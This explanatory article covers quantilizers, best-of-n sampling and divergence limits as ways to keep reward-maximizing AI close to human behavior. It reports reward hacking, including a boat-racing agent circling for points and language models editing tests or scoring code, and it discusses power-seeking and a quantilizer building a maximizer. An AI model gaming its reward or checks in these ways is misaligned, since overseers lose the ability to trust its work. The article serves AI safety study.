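# Staying close to human behavior as a safety constraint on optimization

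## Why keep an optimizer close to human behavior?

Keeping a system close to human behavior is a safety technique for AI systems that learn by maximizing a score. The system starts from what people do, or from a model that imitates people, and may move only a limited distance from that starting point to raise its score. Chatbot developers adopted one version early, with ChatGPT the best-known case, and theorists have worked on stricter versions since the mid-2010s. Every version responds to the same problem, which is that the score is only a stand-in for what people want from a capable system, because nobody can write that down exactly.

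In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward the actions that led to higher rewards. Its policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Somebody has to supply the reward, and Bista (2026) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that a badly designed reward can teach behavior that is "mathematically optimal but practically wrong".

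### An exam and a boat race

A school wants its students to understand a subject. Understanding is the true reward, but the school cannot observe it directly, so it uses exam marks as a proxy reward. A student's policy is how she spends the term and the exam, which may include reading, practicing old papers or copying from a neighbor. Among ordinary students, marks track understanding well enough. When the stakes rise, some students will cheat, which raises their marks but not their understanding. This is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to serve it. The example comes from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

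OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known machine case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that points would reflect racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm worked as intended. Google DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps, because those rewards changed which policy was best.

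OpenAI listed learning from demonstrations as one possible remedy. Almost everyone would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would too.

Language models now do something similar with software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models that tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One excerpt includes the observation that the tests only check a return value, followed by a plan to return success immediately when the input is empty. However, a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

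### Why pressure on a proxy leads to unchecked behavior

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone presses on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is now the usual name for what happens to proxies under optimization. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise. A basketball coach who drafts on height alone will find the team less able than its height suggested.
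- Extremal: optimization pushes into a range where the correlation between proxy and goal never held.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the proxy.

Staying close to human behavior is mainly meant to guard against the extremal mechanism. Suppose a designer scores a thousand possible behaviors, then checks and corrects the scores of the fifty that people commonly show. The other 950 scores may be off by any amount. A mild search for good scores mostly turns up familiar behavior, but a search for the single highest score leads to the most inflated scores, which are among the 950 she never checked. Weak optimization may therefore give no warning of the problem, which is why Demski and Garrabrant find the extremal case especially worrying.

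Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually picture some range of behavior and write a reward that fits it. Their traffic simulator has a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. But an agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the highway on-ramps with the autonomous cars. Highway traffic then flows freely and the average rises, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward, minus the total commute time, was about −57,400 under this policy, compared with about −2,280 under a policy modeled on human driving.

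Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on such cases. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when the policy optimized against the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is stricter than the everyday sense of the term, and it is useful because it identifies cases where the designers would have done better to deploy the base policy without optimizing against the proxy.

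Learned rewards have the same limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The answers come from an existing model, so the reward model is trained only on that kind of answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization then moves the policy toward answers that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone dominate the score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic checker, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer to a math problem. If the checker tests only the final answer, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

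Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always end in failure. Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxies in small simulated worlds (grids, trees, random transition tables) and found that in 19.3 percent of experiments the true reward first rose and then fell. Overoptimization is the phase in which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. Their proxies were blends of the true reward and a randomly drawn one, so the percentage is weak evidence about chatbots, but it is evidence against the idea that every imperfect proxy fails when optimized. There are also limits to what a better proxy can achieve. A pair of rewards is unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, when all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

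### The argument for the constraint

An optimizer kept close to human behavior should rarely do things that people very rarely do, such as circling a lagoon for points or parking across an on-ramp. If a new policy may do anything at most ten times as often as people do, then something people do once in a million times will happen at most once in a hundred thousand, however highly the proxy scores it. This holds even if the designers didn't foresee the behavior and don't know how wrong the proxy is about it. The argument assumes that the bad behavior is rare in the base policy and that the limit is tight enough to keep it rare. The limit also restrains good behavior that people seldom show. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) accept this drawback in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, calling the approach a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies.

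### What can serve as the base

Researchers call the trusted behavior the base policy or reference policy, and they use the term for quite different things.

The most direct base for the constraint is a set of demonstrations recorded from people the designers trust. Cohen and colleagues ask only that these people can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. However, the recordings show only what people did and do not assign a probability to actions they never took.

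Any calculation of a policy's distance from human behavior needs a probability for every action. Behavior cloning estimates these probabilities by training a model, with ordinary supervised learning, to predict what the demonstrators did next. The estimates are least dependable in situations that the demonstrations did not cover, so a policy can be close to the clone but far from how the demonstrators would actually behave.

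A language model trained on human text learns from far more data than a clone trained on demonstrations, but the people who wrote that text were not demonstrating the task at hand. The text also includes fiction, boasts and instructions for cheating, and a model that predicts text well must give all of these some probability. Before applying RLHF, developers usually fine-tune the language model on example answers and use the result as the reference, which is therefore somewhere between a raw language model and a clone.

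### Penalty, budget or selection

Designers can keep a policy close to the base policy by subtracting a multiple of the distance between the two policies from the proxy reward, as is usual in RLHF. They can instead set a hard limit on that distance. Or they can leave the base policy unchanged, draw candidate actions from it and use the proxy only to choose among them. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, while a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of the base distribution, as ranked by the proxy.

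A large enough gain in proxy reward will outweigh a penalty for departing from human behavior. Cohen and colleagues found this when they trained a language model with a constant penalty per token (a word or part of a word). Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and when they raised the penalty enough to stop that, the agent never learned anything. They switched to a network design that enforces a fixed limit on the total departure from human behavior in each conversation.

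### Four ways to measure distance

Write b(a) for the base policy's probability of action a, and p(a) for the new policy's. Four measures recur in the literature.

- The largest probability ratio is the maximum of p(a)/b(a) over all actions.
- The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/b(a)), the average log ratio under the new policy. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
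- The chi-squared divergence is the sum of p(a) × (p(a)/b(a) − 1), the average ratio minus one.
- The total variation distance is half the sum of |p(a) − b(a)|, the amount of probability that has moved. Some authors leave out the half, among them van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*.

The table uses the example of the boat at the mouth of the lagoon, with invented probabilities for four actions. The last three columns show each action's contribution to the total.

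| Action | Base b | New p | Ratio p/b | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the finish | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.208 | −0.150 | 0.150 |
| Race on, with detours for targets | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.271 | 0.357 | 0.105 |
| Slow down to avoid a crash | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle the lagoon | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.230 | 0.900 | 0.045 |
| Whole policy | 1 | 1 | largest: 10 | 0.293 nats | 1.107 | 0.30 |

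Now suppose people circle a hundred times less often, in one case in 10,000, and head for the finish correspondingly more often. The new policy stays the same.

| Measure | People circle 1 time in 100 | People circle 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chi-squared | 1.11 | 100.1 |
| KL | 0.293 nats | 0.749 nats |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The new policy is far stranger by human standards. The largest ratio and chi-squared grow about a hundredfold and KL grows by a factor of two and a half, but total variation hardly changes, so a limit on total variation is a poor safety constraint. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy gain probability, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

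Results in van Erven and Harremoës imply that KL is at most ln(1 + chi-squared), which is at most the log of the largest ratio. In the first table, these three values are 0.293, 0.745 and 2.303. A cap on the largest ratio therefore caps the other measures too, while a cap on KL still allows very large ratios on actions that the new policy rarely takes. All four measures can compare policies' choices in a single situation, as here, or their occupancy measures, which are the distributions of situations they visit over time.

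### Direction and totals

KL depends on the order of the two policies. Safety work normally uses KL(new‖base), which averages over what the new policy does. The reverse, KL(base‖new), averages over what the base does, so a new habit barely changes it. In the case where people circle once in 10,000 times, circling adds 0.691 nats to KL(new‖base) and a slightly negative amount to the reverse. If people never circled, KL(new‖base) would be infinite and the reverse would still be under 0.3 nats. Imitation learning controls the other direction, KL(people‖imitator), which penalizes an imitator for missing what people do and much less for allowing a little of what they never do.

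KL also accumulates over an episode. For a model that writes one token at a time, the KL of a whole episode is the expected sum of the KL at each step, so a seemingly negligible 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Van Erven and Harremoës show that if a policy confines itself to some set of outcomes and keeps their relative frequencies, its KL from the base policy is minus the log of that set's probability under the base. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a budget of 10 nats lets a policy always behave in a way that the base policy behaves once in 22,000 episodes. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens at 0.01 nats per token accumulates 1,000 nats. Probability ratios also compound, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to consider the total KL rather than the per-token figure.

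## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions. A cap on the largest probability ratio is the strictest of the distance limits above, and the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility under that cap. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work ahead of a 2016 workshop, describes a quantilizer based on human behavior as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

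### A worked example

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps only those at the top of the list, stopping when their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would push the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only the part of that action's probability that fits. It then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to clear a backlog of customer complaints, using the number it closes in a day as the proxy. The base policy is what the company's own staff would do. The last column shows a hidden cost, in the same units as the proxy, which the designers left out and cannot see. All the numbers are invented.

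| Action | Closed per day (proxy) | Base b | 0.1-quantilizer | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything unread | 500 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2,200 |
| Send everyone one stock reply | 200 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 200 |
| Group similar complaints and answer each group | 90 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Answer the easiest first | 70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Adapt old replies | 60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer in order of arrival | 50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
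| Telephone each customer | 30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer the most serious first | 25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the help page first | 10 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave most of it until tomorrow | 5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The top three actions have a total base probability of 0.05, so the quantilizer keeps all of them and half of the fourth. On average, the staff close 46 complaints a day and the quantilizer closes 94. A maximizer closes 500 without reading any of them. After subtracting the hidden cost, the staff score 42, the quantilizer 54 and the maximizer −1,700.

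With q = 1, the quantilizer is the base policy. As q shrinks toward zero, it turns into a maximizer that considers only actions the base policy sometimes takes.

### The bound on hidden costs

Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of action a. The quantilizer either drops an action or divides its base probability (or part of it) by q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

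Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. The factor is 10 when q = 0.1 and 100 when q = 0.01. In the example, the staff's average hidden cost is 0.001 × 2,200 + 0.009 × 200 = 4, so with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's is at most 40. It is exactly 40 because both actions with hidden costs are at the top of the ranking. If those actions had low proxy scores instead, the quantilizer would never choose them.

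The designers need a figure for how much hidden harm people cause on average, but they don't need to know which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The picker will very likely get a good one without inspecting any.

The bound also covers disasters caused by a single action. If c(a) is 1 for a disastrous action and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. A disaster that people cause rarely enough therefore stays rare. But if people cause it once in a hundred decisions, the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 1, which gives no protection.

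Finally, c(a) can be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward. If the average overstatement under the base policy is k, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. For the complaints, this gives a lower bound of 94 − 4/0.1 = 54.

### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and what its average is under the base policy. Among strategies that keep the agent's expected cost to at most 1/q times that average, whatever the cost turns out to be, none earns more expected proxy reward than the q-quantilizer.

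The proof uses an adversary who sees the agent's strategy and then chooses where to put the cost. If the strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, the adversary puts all the cost on that action. The base policy rarely takes it, so a very large cost there adds little to the base policy's average but pushes the agent's expected cost over the limit. Any strategy that respects the limit must therefore keep this ratio at or below 1/q for every action. The quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under that restriction by taking the best-scoring actions 1/q times as often as the base policy does, continuing down the list until the probability runs out.

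Cutting off the very top of the ranking as well would lose proxy reward without improving the worst case. The designers in Taylor's theorem don't know whether errors gather at the top, and an adversary could just as easily put the cost on the action in fourth place. In practice, an absurdly good score is often a sign of error, and cutting off the top would have worked in the complaints example. A designer who has reason to think the proxy gets worse at the extremes can do better than a plain quantilizer.

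Agents that weigh reward against human-likeness and then settle on one action do especially badly against the adversary. In the example, suppose an agent scores each action by its proxy minus λ × ln(1/b(a)), so that rare actions lose points, and takes the action with the highest score. It closes every complaint unread for any λ below about 79 and always answers in order of arrival for any λ above that, with no setting that produces anything in between. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the problem is worse when actions form a continuum, like steering angles. Each exact angle then has a base probability of zero, so an agent that always chooses one exact angle has no limit on its hidden cost.

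### When the hidden part of the reward can be good

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the designers left out can only make things worse. Carey dropped this assumption to see how much of the guarantee still holds. In Carey's "robust reward problem", the true reward is the proxy plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that the hidden part averages at least −k under the human demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it properly in the demonstrations.

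What an agent can guarantee depends on whether the hidden part has a ceiling, a floor or neither.

| Hidden part of the reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | In the complaints example (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer: its expected proxy minus k/q | 54 at q = 0.1 |
| Never below −c, no ceiling | Maximizer (highest proxy minus c) or imitator (base policy's proxy minus k), whichever is higher | 500 − c or 42 |
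| No ceiling and no floor | Imitator: base policy's proxy minus k | 42 |

With a ceiling above zero, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the ceiling rises. Suppose the ceiling is 10 complaints' worth of hidden benefit. If the 90 percent of staff behavior that the quantilizer discards all has this benefit, the 10 percent it keeps can have an average hidden loss of 130 while the staff's overall average stays at −4. This lowers the guarantee from 54 to −36.

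If hidden losses are capped at c but hidden benefits are unlimited, the adversary puts enormous benefits on the actions the quantilizer discards and the full loss c on every action it keeps. The quantilizer then guarantees only 94 − c, while a maximizer with the same worst-case loss guarantees 500 − c, so there is no reason to quantilize. Maximizing has the best guarantee if c is below 458, and imitation does if c is higher.

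Without either limit, any departure from the base policy is dangerous. An agent that departs from it must take some action more often than people do and another less often. The adversary can assign a loss to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized so that people's average outcome stays the same while the agent's gets worse. Both amounts can be arbitrarily large, so the agent's average loss can be too.

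The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether a ceiling is realistic. A ceiling is plausible for a narrow task, where the designers can list the benefits they want and worry only about side effects, but much less plausible for an agent that runs a hospital or a company, where ordinary decisions do a great deal of unmeasured good and unmeasured harm. If the two cancel out in human behavior, the average looks harmless, but a quantilizer may multiply the harm without keeping the good. MIRI reports that Taylor also identified this weakness, noting that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

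### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that invites gaming:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out from between two hills as fast as possible, but the proxy is how far to the right it is at each moment. Carey recorded 901 human runs.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy is how far it leans forward on average. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs.
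- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The 380 human runs came from a public dataset.

Carey made a quantilizer by ranking the recorded runs by proxy reward, keeping the top fraction q and training a network to imitate them. He tested values of q as low as 0.01, with five random seeds. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the runs and a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy.

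The reinforcement learning agents gamed all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. A quantilizer clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong, since imitation was one of the baselines.

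The theory would not have predicted that the quantilizers would do best in Hopper. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the only task where the hidden part of the reward has a ceiling. The quantilizers probably did well in Hopper because people who leaned forward more also hopped better, which made the top-ranked runs better examples to copy. The worst-case guarantee doesn't require this correlation, though it affects average performance. The networks were also only approximate quantilizers trained on limited data. At q = 0.01, about 38 runs are left to imitate in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The experiments are decent evidence that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but weak evidence that it is worth the extra effort compared with imitation.

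### Ten choices in a row

This guarantee applies to a single decision. MIRI notes that, by Taylor's own analysis, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes ten independent choices and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, so that each comes from the top tenth of human behavior. A person would make ten such choices in a row once in 10^10 attempts, but the agent does it every time. The guarantee therefore weakens from a factor of 10 for one choice to a factor of 10 billion for the whole sequence.

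The alternative is to quantilize the whole sequence by ranking complete plans and picking from the top fraction q. A two-round game shows the difference. In each round, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base policy picks uniformly at random, and q is 1/8.

- An agent that quantilizes each round separately always names numbers above 0.875. Its average total is 1.875, and the base policy plays like this once in 64 games.
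- An agent that quantilizes the pair picks among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its average total is about 1.67, and the base policy plays like this once in 8 games.

The second agent keeps the original bound by giving up some score, and it has to give up more over longer sequences. To keep the total ratio at 10 over ten independent choices, an agent that uses the same q at every step needs q = 0.79, which makes each choice at most 1.26 times as likely as it would be for a person.

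Quantilizing each choice separately is acceptable if the hidden costs add up, meaning the damage from each choice doesn't depend on the others. The bound then applies to each choice, and the total cost is still at most 1/q times the base policy's. Taylor discussed this assumption in a 2015 forum post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, and gave an extreme example of how it can fail. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy does either with equal probability. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. By choosing when to buy and sell, the system could write the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under the base policy, but the full sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

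Quantilizing each trade independently would not produce such a program, since nothing coordinates the trades. But the example shows that limiting each step does not limit the steps' combined effect. A designer who quantilizes whole episodes faces the same question if the system runs thousands of them and damage can build up from one to the next.

### Corrupted rewards

Trust can also come from sources other than human behavior. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few states because of a bug, a faulty sensor or tampering. They proved that an ordinary reinforcement learner can do almost as badly as possible in this setting. An agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward can do as badly, because it still ends up preferring one particular state, which may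 be corrupt.

Their quantilizer visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and that, for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of at least δ.

If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968, and at least 3.2 percent of states pass it. Even if every corrupt state passes, a state picked at random from those that pass is corrupt at most 3.2 percent of the time. The agent earns a true reward of at least 0.968 with a probability of at least 0.968, so its average true reward is at least about 0.94. It loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards.

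Everitt and colleagues found that this doesn't carry over directly to choosing among policies. If an agent can reach a corrupt state with very high reward by many routes, most of the top-ranked policies pass through that state, and picking one at random only picks a route to it. They fixed this by making sure that the policies under consideration draw their reward from different states, but they describe the resulting method as suitable only for theory. A base policy made of human behavior also avoids the problem if people rarely enter the corrupt state by any route. The number of routes doesn't matter then, because the ratio bound applies to any set of policies taken together.

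The paper also reports a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appears to give a reward of 1 but really gives 0, and one to four good tiles give 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.01, while the quantilizers earned 0.67 to 0.77. With one good tile, where the assumption that good states are plentiful does not hold, the quantilizers earned only 0.05 to 0.38, depending on the threshold. The threshold recommended by the theory did worst. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

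Circling the lagoon had raised the CoastRunners boat's score by only about 20 percent, so Everitt and colleagues expected that a quantilizer could give up that gain and choose from a large range of policies that win the race.

### Quantilal control

In a 2018 LessWrong post, Vanessa Kosoy described a middle way between quantilizing single actions and quantilizing whole plans. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and each action changes the odds of the next state. Each state has an unknown penalty, which the agent incurs whenever it is there. The designers know only the base policy's average penalty.

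A policy is "quantilal" if it has the best worst-case result under these conditions. Kosoy showed that this means maximizing

expected proxy reward − η × (largest ratio between the two occupancy measures),

where η is the base policy's average penalty. If the agent spends five times as much of its time in some state as people do, the worst case is that the whole penalty is on that state, and the agent pays 5η.

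The agent can follow such a policy without remembering its past if future rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds the guaranteed value in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. However, the quantilal policy can no longer be described simply as a random pick from the top fraction, because some ways of dividing time among states cannot be achieved by any policy.

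Kosoy's method assumes that each state carries its own penalty. In the share-trading example, if a state records only the latest trade, the system spends at most twice as much time in "sold" as the base policy does, but it can still write its program. The limit would help only if the state included the whole record of trades, and the number of possible records is enormous. The method also requires advance knowledge of how actions affect the world.

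### The base distribution and the choice of q

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average hidden error. The usual reply is to use human behavior, which has a track record. Even then, a bad habit that makes up 1 percent of human behavior can make up all of a 0.01-quantilizer's behavior if it scores well on the proxy.

A very accurate model of one person in one situation may assign nearly all the probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could widen the base distribution to include many people, or the various ideas that one person might have happened to think of. That would add good options but also rare, bad ones, and Taylor's theorems don't determine how wide the base should be.

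Critics also argue that quantilizers are too weak to be useful. The LessWrong contributor itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose whole strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, about ten bits for q = 0.001. itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it. The equivalence is a good guide to how much a quantilizer can achieve, but using ten bits to choose among human-like plans is safer than using them to choose among arbitrary ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers argue that quantilizing restricts an agent's planning and execution equally in good and bad directions, and they do not expect its benefits to justify this restriction.

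A designer who finds a quantilizer too weak can always lower q. Demski and Garrabrant call this a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until a failure that may be sudden. The complaints example behaves in just this way:

| q | Complaints closed (visible) | Hidden cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the staff) | 46 | 4 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 73 | 13 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 94 | 40 | 54 |
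| 0.05 | 118 | 80 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 400 | −170 |
| Top action only | 500 | 2,200 | −1,700 |

The designers see only the second column, which improves all the way down. True reward peaks near q = 0.3, and by q = 0.05 it is lower than if the company had left the work to its staff.

The theory offers a way to set q. A designer who knows k can calculate the guarantee, expected proxy minus k/q, for each value of q and choose the q that makes it highest. With k = 4, this gives q = 0.3. But this choice is sensitive to the estimate of k. A designer who believed k was 0.4 when it was really 4 would calculate a guarantee of 190 at q = 0.01, choose that setting and get −170. Hidden costs are hard to estimate, so in practice the safe course is to start near q = 1 and assume a high k.

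### Successors and power-seeking

An advanced quantilizer might write new software or build other agents, and Demski and Garrabrant object that it has no special reason to make them quantilizers too. A similar worry arose earlier about satisficers, which are agents content with any result above some threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer because that would be a very effective way to exceed the threshold.

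MIRI argues that quantilizers have some protection, which satisficers lack, against handing their decisions over to a maximizer. If the base policy almost never does this, a quantilizer will rarely do it either, however high the proxy reward. By Taylor's bound, if people do it once in 100,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 1,000. This argument works well for an agent that handles complaints but poorly for one that does machine learning research, because the people the research agent imitates build optimizers every day and hardly ever build quantilizers.

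Earlier work by Alexander Turner and others showed that for most reward functions the best policy keeps its options open, for example by staying alive, which they treat as a form of seeking power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that this tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimization. It also appears in agents that satisfice, agents that pick the best of k random options, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

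A Pac-Man example illustrates the argument. Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 1/3 takes the best outcome, so it survives in four of the six cases. In general, if one group of outcomes contains n copies of another, then for any set of values, at least n times as many reorderings favor the larger group as favor the smaller one. Staying alive and gaining resources open up far more outcomes than they close off, so most goals favor them.

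The uniform base matters a great deal here because it favors power even before any optimization. An agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes uniformly at random survives two times out of three. More generally, a uniform distribution over outcomes gives most of its weight to those an agent can reach only with many options open. People, by contrast, seldom try to seize control of resources on a large scale. MIRI argues that if such plans are bizarre by the standards of the base distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt them. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to some other base distributions, but they have not proved it. Their theorem also counts goals and does not give the probability that any particular agent will seek power. For a quantilizer, Taylor's bound limits that probability to 1/q times the rate at which the base policy seeks power, so the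 theorem is mainly a reason not to build the base from a uniform distribution over outcomes.

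## What happens when a system picks the best of several human-like samples?

Quantilizing requires knowing where the top fraction q of the base policy begins, but nobody can list and rank everything a language model might write. Best-of-n only requires drawing n independent samples from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, so a developer can use it even on a model that another company hosts. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that choosing the best of just four answers made a significant difference to human preferences.

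### No action becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return an action only if that action is among the n samples. An action with base probability b(a) turns up n × b(a) times on average, so the chance that it turns up at all is no higher than that. If B(a) is the probability that best-of-n returns action a, then

B(a) ≤ n × b(a).

This is the quantilizer's bound with q = 1/n, so the expected hidden cost is at most n times the base policy's, for any cost function and any way of breaking ties.

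When no two actions have the same score, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. Let F be the chance that a random sample scores no higher than a, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. Action a wins when all n samples score no higher than a but not all of them score lower, so

B(a) = Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G) × (Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹).

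The first factor is b(a). The second is a sum of n terms, each at most 1, which gives the bound again. The factorization also shows that only rare actions near the top of the ranking become almost n times as likely.

If each sample is a complete answer, the bound covers the whole answer, however long it is. If the system instead picks the best of n at each of k steps, the bound for the whole sequence is nᵏ. The same compounding weakens a quantilizer that chooses step by step.

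### The distance in nats

The KL divergence is easiest to derive when the base policy has so many possible answers that it almost never repeats one. Describe each answer by its rank u, the fraction of base answers that score lower. Under the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the probability ratio at that rank. KL is the average log of this ratio, or ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). For the highest of n ranks, ln u averages −1/n, so

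KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by 1/q, so its KL is ln(1/q).

| n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 6.91 nats |

The two methods have the same cap on the probability ratio, but best-of-n stays up to one nat closer to the base policy because it doesn't always draw a top-ranked sample. With ten samples, all of them miss the top tenth of the ranking 35 percent of the time, and the system then returns something more ordinary.

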